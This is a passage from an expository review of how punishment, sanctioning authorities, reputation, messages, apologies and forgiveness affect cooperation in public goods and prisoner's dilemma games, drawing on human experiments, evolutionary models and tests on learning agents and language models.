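Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups never replaced the first manager they elected, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections. Seyedin and colleagues compare this to entrenched leadership in human institutions. But agents in single-model groups had little to gain from replacing one copy with another, and the mixed groups were already cooperating almost fully. To test whether agents would remove a bad manager, researchers could take control of a manager and have it fine contributors.

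### When the authority penalises punishers

An authority may also ban peer punishment, as states ban vigilantism. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, August 2026) examines what happens if an authority penalises punishers. In its evolutionary model, 10,000 players on a grid tend to copy successful neighbours. Players either defect, only cooperate, cooperate and punish defectors, or cooperate and reward cooperators. An institution can subtract 1 point per interaction from players of the types it targets.

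Cooperation was highest when the institution penalised only defectors. When it instead penalised those who punished their peers, cooperation fell almost to zero, below its level with no institution. The punishers were also cooperators, so penalising them removed both their cooperation and the deterrent they provided. Penalising both defectors and punishers raised cooperation less than penalising defectors alone.

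Two of the model's assumptions limit what this result implies about banning peer punishment. Its peer punishers target only defectors, so a ban in the model cannot prevent antisocial punishment or feuds, which are the main reasons to want one. The institution is also weak, because its 1-point penalty is smaller than the 2 points a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (5 points instead of 3). With a penalty above 2 points, cooperating would earn more against any opponent, and the institution would not need peer punishers.

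Even under the best policy, fewer than a quarter of players were still cooperating at the end of the simulations where targeting made a difference. In those simulations, a peer punisher gave up 0.6 points to take 3 from another player. When the fine was 1 point or less, cooperation disappeared regardless of whom the institution penalised. An authority should therefore be able to deter defection by itself before it stops peers from punishing.

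### Recognising an authority

Agents can coordinate on an authority's rules only if they know which authority the group obeys. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated farming community with a newcomer run by GPT-4, whose only instruction was to be a good citizen. One or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other agents followed fixed programs. They verbally criticised anyone who harvested the wrong fruit, and when there were several chieftains, they all obeyed the same one.

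Some newcomers had an added module that estimated, for each possible action, whether the community would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. The module gave each chieftain a weight and reduced it whenever the chieftain's judgement differed from the community's. If each mismatch halves the weight, for example, a chieftain whom the community ignores keeps a sixteenth of its influence after four mismatches.

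Newcomers with the module followed the right chieftain at least 90 percent of the time, while those without it often failed to settle on the right fruit. When the community ignored its only chieftain, newcomers with the module learned to do the same if they had five other agents to learn from, but often obeyed the chieftain if they had just one. Each condition had only three runs.

The module identifies the authority that others obey, whether or not its rules are good. An agent that uses the module in a community with a harmful rule would learn to follow that rule. Agents in the experiment also never had to pay to fine others, so it does not show whether an agent would pay to enforce what the authority had announced.

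### What researchers have tested on artificial agents

Few of the human results in this section have a direct counterpart among artificial agents.

| Human result | Closest test on artificial agents |
|---|---|
| Majorities never allow fines on high contributors | Agents in *Internal vs. External* voted on rules, but nothing enforced the rules they adopted |
| Requiring agreement blocks some fines, including deserved ones | None known |
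| Targets retaliate less against outsiders than against victims | None known in which agents could identify and answer a punisher |
| People move to groups with sanctions | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues: some models nearly always chose such groups, while o1-mini usually avoided them |
| A single punisher can sustain cooperation | Seyedin and colleagues: managers helped in mixed groups that contained a persistent free rider |
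| People prefer a fund that also punishes those who do not pay into it | None known; the regulator in Ng and Shen's market cost the agents nothing |

Restrictions chosen by vote would be simple to test. Researchers could repeat Ertan and colleagues' ballot with language-model agents and have the program block any fine the group had not voted to allow. They would also need groups given the same restrictions without a vote, because a model may have learned from human writing that fining generous people is wrong and vote against it for that reason, without expecting any benefit.

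### Agents with different owners

A company that runs all the agents in a team can act as their authority, since it can read their records and change or remove any of them. Agents from different companies may have no shared authority. In Ng and Shen's market, the regulator was part of the simulation, so it saw every trade and could deduct points from anyone. Outside a simulation, a platform that hosts the agents' dealings could act as the regulator, but only for what happens on the platform.

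Even a platform operator with full records may not know whom to punish. Idowu and colleagues point out that when several agents drift into a harmful pattern together, investigators may be unable to say which of them caused it. They also warn that heavy penalties can discourage useful coordination along with collusion.

An owner can also easily copy an agent, alter it slightly and relaunch it under a new name. This especially weakens escalating penalties, which depend on an agent's record. In Ng and Shen's scheme, an owner who relaunched an agent after each warning would never pay a fine. A platform could hold owners responsible for all their agents or charge for each new identity, though honest newcomers would also have to pay that charge.

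Regulators can also come to favour those they regulate. Idowu and colleagues note that human agencies rotate their staff to prevent this. But rotation may weaken enforcement. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiments, permanent managers secured the most cooperation, elected managers less, and managers who changed every round the least. Companies that send agents to a shared platform would face a similar choice, and would also have to trust the platform's operator not to favour its own agents.

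## Proportionate penalties, reputation, communication and repair

Where agents have no shared authority, any punishment must come from the agents themselves. Designers can still change the size of the fines, who sees them, what agents can say to one another and how they restore cooperation after a defection.

### Scaling the fine to the harm

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) built agents that impose larger fines for more harmful actions and punish less often when fines don't work.

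Each agent first trains a neural network to recognise harmful behaviour. The network receives what the agent observes, including the other agents' actions, and spreads probability over the actions open to one particular agent. Training shifts probability towards the actions that most reduce the observer's own reward. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The size of the fine is

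share of the maximum fine = probability of the action taken ÷ highest probability of any action

Suppose an agent has four possible actions, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two actions are defections because their probabilities are above 0.25, the equal share. They bring 100 and 75 percent of the maximum fine, and the fee shrinks in the same proportion. In a public goods game where each agent had 1 token, agents that contributed nothing received the maximum fine. The fine fell to 79 percent of the maximum for agents that contributed 0.1 tokens, 70 percent for those that contributed 0.2, and zero for those that contributed the whole token.

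The agent then decides at random whether to impose the fine, with a probability that depends on past results:

probability of punishing = 1 − (past periods in which fines failed ÷ all past periods)

Fines count as failing in a period if the target defects at least as often as in the previous period, or about as often as its average so far, unless it has almost stopped defecting. The probability starts at 1.

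In the tests, the maximum fee equalled the maximum fine, so punishing was expensive. The public goods game had five agents and a marginal return of 0.6, so an agent lost 0.4 for each token it contributed. The other four agents could each fine a non-contributor, so in theory a fine of just over 0.1 from each was enough to deter free riding. In the simulations, agents contributed fully at every fee tested once the maximum fine reached 0.3.

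Tang and colleagues also used four grid games. The scores below are the group's total reward from the game. Two columns show the scores when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, or made agents punish every defection.

| Game | How an agent defects | Full method | Random network | Always punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Takes a coin of its partner's colour, which loses the partner 2 points | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
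| Snow | Leaves others to clear the snow | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Hunting | Hunts a hare alone instead of a stag with others | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Berries | Picks forbidden berries, which makes the others less valuable | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The method matched or beat seven alternatives. Ordinary learners with an added punishing action kept defecting in most of the games. One alternative rewarded agents for punishing as the group did, like Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier. In the coin game, both agents trained this way ended up punishing every action and collected no coins.

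Accurate targeting was essential, since scores collapsed when a random network chose the targets. Adapting the probability of punishing made almost no difference when agents met only their own kind, because they soon stopped defecting. It did help against programs that always defected, because an agent that always punished them kept paying fees without changing their behavior. The scores leave out fees and fines, so they do not measure welfare.

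A persistent defector can also exploit the adaptive rule, because the probability of punishment falls to about 9 percent after ten failed periods in a row. An opponent that planned far enough ahead could learn to accept the early fines and then defect with little risk of punishment.

These tests could not have produced second-order free riding or feuds. The agents learn how to play, but a fixed formula determines when they punish, so they cannot leave punishing to others. The formula is based only on moves in the game, not on fines, so no agent can punish another for having punished it.

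Antisocial punishment was unlikely because a contribution in a public goods game always raises the other agents' rewards, so a well-trained network will not mark it as defection. But the network measures harm to the punisher, not whether an agent broke a rule. If two agents compete for one contract, an honest rival's success also reduces the punisher's reward, and the network could learn to treat that success as an offence.

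### Showing everyone who punished whom

If agents sometimes punish the wrong targets, one remedy is to let the whole group see the punishments and respond. Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight* tested this with 324 students at Brown University. Groups of four played 15 rounds of the standard game with the one-to-three fine, in eight versions.

| What players learned about fines | Second fining stage | Past record shown | Contribution | Earnings |
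|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not who imposed them (fixed labels) | No | No | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Who fined whom | No | Yes | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Who fined whom | Yes | No | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Who fined whom | Yes | Yes | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| Not who imposed them (changing labels) | No | No | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| Who fined them | No | Yes | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Who fined them | Yes | No | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Who fined them | Yes | Yes | 13.7 | 26.6 |

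Players who saw every fine kept the same labels throughout and could punish anyone in a second fining stage. Players who saw only the fines they received got new labels each round and could use the second stage only to punish those who had punished them.

Contributions were lowest in the version closest to Nikiforakis's experiment, where players could retaliate and had no record of past behaviour. They were highest when players had such a record, saw everything and could punish anyone twice a round. This version did significantly better than the one with fixed labels and anonymous fines (*p* = 0.014).

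When Kamei and Putterman added only the past record to full information with two fining stages, contributions rose from 14.9 to 18.3 tokens. Without the record, players never learned who had fined them in the second stage, and many seem to have saved their fines for that stage. Second-stage fines and fees came to 1.87 tokens per player per round, compared with 0.74 in the first stage. With the record, which revealed these late fines, the second-stage figure fell to 0.50.

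Onlookers rarely disciplined people who punished wrongly, but the targets of fines became more selective about retaliating. In the most successful version, only 5.6 percent of fines on people who had contributed less than their punisher led to retaliation. Antisocial fines were 7.6 times as likely to provoke it, which implies a rate of about 43 percent, though there were few such cases. Kamei and Putterman suggest that people learn which fines the group accepts by seeing the whole pattern.

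Full information did not help in Rennes or Melbourne. The Rennes students' labels changed every round, so no one's bad record carried over to the next. The Melbourne students could exchange fines for as long as they liked. The Brown students, however, had to return to contributing after at most two fining stages, which gave free riders a chance to reform and may have let anger cool.

### When a reputation makes punishing worthwhile

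People who know that someone punishes defection may cooperate with that person from the start, a benefit that an anonymous punisher doesn't get. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012) built an evolutionary model of this in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*. Players meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up 1 point to give the other 4. The recipient can then give up 1 point to make the donor lose 3, whether or not the donor helped.

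Recipients may punish defectors, cooperators, everyone or nobody. Some donors always help and some never do. The rest are opportunists. When they know how a recipient behaves, they help only if it punishes defectors and no one else.

Suppose all donors are opportunists who refuse when they know nothing about the recipient. If *λ* is the probability that a donor knows, a recipient who punishes refusals receives the benefit with probability *λ* and otherwise pays the fee. In a large population, punishing pays when

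*λ* > fee ÷ (fee + benefit)

With a fee of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 20 percent. Cooperation almost disappears in the model below that level, but above it, cooperation and the punishment of defectors spread even when they start out rare. A reputation for punishing cooperators doesn't help the punisher, because it only gives opportunists a reason not to cooperate. Hilbe and Traulsen argue that antisocial punishment flourished in models like Rand and Nowak's because those models assumed anonymity.

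This result still holds if a small share of reputations are inaccurate. When donors knew a recipient's reputation 30 percent of the time, punishers of defectors remained common even when up to about 10 percent of reputations were wrong.

In large groups, it is harder for players to know enough about one another's punishing habits. In a public goods game with five players, a pot multiplied by 3 and a fee of half a token, players must know everyone else's habits at least 45 percent of the time. With ten players, the formula for groups gives a threshold of 63 percent, although each player is less likely to know everyone else's habits.

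Software agents could easily meet these thresholds if a platform published their records. But Dasgupta and Musolesi's Q-learners did not punish at a loss even when they had public reputations, so individual learners may miss a benefit that spreads through a population in an evolutionary model. Agents also need to agree on what a record means. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that players who apply the same norm to incomplete or unreliable information can reach different judgments, and that these disagreements can make cooperation break down.

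### Accountability and revenge

When punishers are named, their targets also know whom to retaliate against. Hilbe and Traulsen model retaliation that always occurs by raising the punisher's fee from 1 point to 3, the size of the fine, which moves the threshold to about 43 percent. If the punisher pays the original fee as well, punishing costs 4 points and the threshold is 50 percent. If targets retaliate against only a quarter of fines, as in the reshuffled groups at Royal Holloway, the expected cost is 1.75 points and the threshold is about 30 percent.

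On these figures, naming punishers is most dangerous when only the target learns the name. The punisher then risks retaliation without gaining a reputation among the others. This fits the poor results at Brown when players saw only the fines they received and could retaliate immediately.

The model leaves out one danger of full visibility because its donors cannot earn a reputation for retaliating. If everyone sees that a real free rider retaliates after every fine, potential punishers may leave that player alone, just as agent A learned to leave agent B alone in the earlier illustration.

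A platform could try to hold agents accountable without exposing them to revenge by publishing how often each agent fines cooperators, but not who imposed any particular fine. In a group of four, a target might still guess who fined it. None of these experiments tested such a record.

### Adding words to fines

Targets may retaliate less if they understand what a fine is for. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (2016), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues tested this with 192 students in Valencia. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds without fines, ten with them and ten more without. In the middle rounds, players could fine one another at the one-to-three rate, learn who had fined them, and then fine again.

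Some groups could send a free message with the first fining stage, naming the amount everyone should contribute and choosing one of three reasons. In others, anyone who fined in the second stage had to write to the target. The table includes two versions of an earlier experiment, run by the same laboratory with only one fining stage.

| Fining stages | Messages | Contribution with fines | Earnings before fines | Earnings with fines |
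|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 10.0 | 25.1 | 22.6 |
| 2 | First stage | 15.0 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| 2 | Second stage | 15.4 | 24.9 | 25.7 |
| 2 | Both | 14.1 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| 1 | None | 10.7 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| 1 | First stage | 14.5 | 24.9 | 28.0 |

Messages raised contributions and earnings whether or not players could retaliate. Sending messages at both stages was no better than sending them at one. The benefit of messages is consistent with the 14-feature study, where communication was the strongest predictor of how punishment affected earnings.

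Fines look less beneficial when earnings are compared with those in the first ten rounds. Without messages, earnings fell by about 2.4 tokens once fines were available. With messages and two fining stages, earnings stayed roughly the same. Only the groups with messages and a single fining stage clearly gained. This comparison somewhat understates the value of fines, because contributions usually decline over time without them. No group had messages without fines in the middle rounds, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement depended on fines.

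Players used the messages mainly to explain and coordinate. In over 70 percent of first-stage messages, they gave the reason that everyone would be better off, and in at most a tenth they threatened consequences. They asked for an average of between 15 and 16 tokens, close to what groups paid in. Messages did not change how much players fined each other in the first stage, and there is only some evidence that they reduced fines in the second.

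Second-stage messages worked surprisingly well, given that players could write only to someone they were fining. Many messages were friendly, and in others players asked for the full 20 tokens. Some players may have imposed a small fine just so they could send a message.

### Forgiving some defections

Even a well-explained punishment can rest on a mistake. Tit-for-tat players retaliate against every apparent defection, including cooperative moves they have misread. Generous tit-for-tat also cooperates after cooperation, but it forgives some defections. According to Grim, Nowak and Sigmund (1992) showed that generous tit-for-tat overtakes tit-for-tat when players make errors.

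A player who forgives too often invites exploitation. For example, *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* describes Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0.

Suppose a player defects once against a partner who forgives with probability *g*, then goes back to cooperating. The defection gains 2 points. In the next round, the partner defects with probability 1 − *g*, and the player then gets 0 instead of 3. In a long game, the defection does not pay if

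3 × (1 − *g*) > 2

so *g* must be below one third. (Defecting in every round pays only if *g* is above one half, so one third is the stricter limit.) Generous tit-for-tat therefore forgives about one defection in three.

This much forgiveness ends most feuds quickly. Players answer each defection with another two thirds of the time, so by the earlier feud formula, one mistake leads to an average of three defections, including the mistake itself. If players misread 1 percent of moves, two generous players cooperate about 98 percent of the time in the long run, compared with half the time for two tit-for-tat players.

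Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2009), in *Direct Reciprocity with Costly Punishment*, asked whether players would do better by punishing defection. They added a third move to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gives up points to punish the partner, and simulated how strategies spread through a population. A player who cooperated gave up 1 point and the partner gained 3, while punishing took 4 points from the partner.

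Selection favoured generous tit-for-tat over strategies that used fines. Even when players in the simulations gave up only 0.1 points to punish, they answered defection with defection much more often than with a fine. The option to punish did not increase cooperation. But the players were less forgiving than they should have been according to the theory, and seldom cooperated with a partner who had just defected.

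Rand and colleagues studied only pairs, so Roberts's objection that the Boston result does not carry over to larger groups applies here too. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) conclude that players who deal with many partners at once need to forgive more, so agents in that position may need to as well.

People cooperate more when their partner is generous. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, participants played against either generous computer programs, which forgave readily, or extortionate ones, which were designed to secure the larger share of the gains. Participants cooperated in 67.7 percent of rounds with the generous programs and 34.2 percent with the extortionate ones, although both gave them similar incentives to cooperate. The generous programs earned over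 18 percent more than the extortionate ones.

### Apologies between language models

Forgiveness is safer when the offender gives some sign that it will behave better next time. *From Apology to Action* tested whether language models' apologies are such a sign. The researchers told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, read the other's decision and message, and then made one more move.

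After defecting against a partner that had cooperated, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then cooperated at least 96 percent of the time. Their partners cooperated with the apologiser less often, in about 66 percent of cases for GPT-5.5 copies and about 46 percent for Gemini copies. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73 percent of cases after apologising for such a defection and in 41 percent when it had not apologised.

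Mistral Large 3's apologies meant less. It apologised even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Both copies then defected in all 30 of these cases where they had no record of earlier rounds.

In a second experiment, an apologising copy could also offer compensation by taking over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers cases where one copy had defected against a cooperator. The last three columns count only apologies with compensation.

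| Model | Offered compensation | Average offer (points) | Apologiser cooperated next | Partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

For Claude, compensation predicted less cooperation. Both copies cooperated in 3 of the 14 cases with compensation and in 9 of the 16 with an apology alone. Compensation is therefore not a reliable sign of good intentions in every model, and an agent that forgave anyone who compensated it would do well with some models and badly with others.

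The models chose when to apologise and pay, so these figures do not show that apologies or payments caused cooperation. Researchers could test that by inserting apologies and payments at random. They would also need to pair different models, since each model was paired only with a copy of itself, and to run more rounds, because one further move cannot show whether cooperation lasts. The agents could not fine each other, so the study did not test whether an apology would stop a cycle of retaliatory fines.

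### Leaving a partner or rewarding one

Agents that can choose their partners may not need to fine or forgive a defector, because they can leave. Leaving doesn't directly destroy any tokens, and it gives the defector no fine to retaliate against. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, honest agents earned far more when they could choose their trading partners than when they could fine one another.

This works for trade between pairs but not for a benefit that nobody can be kept from using, such as clean air. A defector can also move to partners who don't know its record. Pleasant and Barclay found that competition to be chosen as a partner can encourage antisocial punishment.

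Rewards don't destroy tokens as fines do, but the group has to keep paying them. In the standard game, free riding gains a player 12 tokens when the others contribute everything. To cancel that gain with rewards alone, the others must give each contributor at least 12 tokens every round. If each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, every contributor pays 12 and receives 12, so the group loses nothing. But a member who accepts rewards and gives none saves 12 tokens a round. In the earlier example, a member who leaves fining to others saves only 2 tokens, and only when there is someone to fine.
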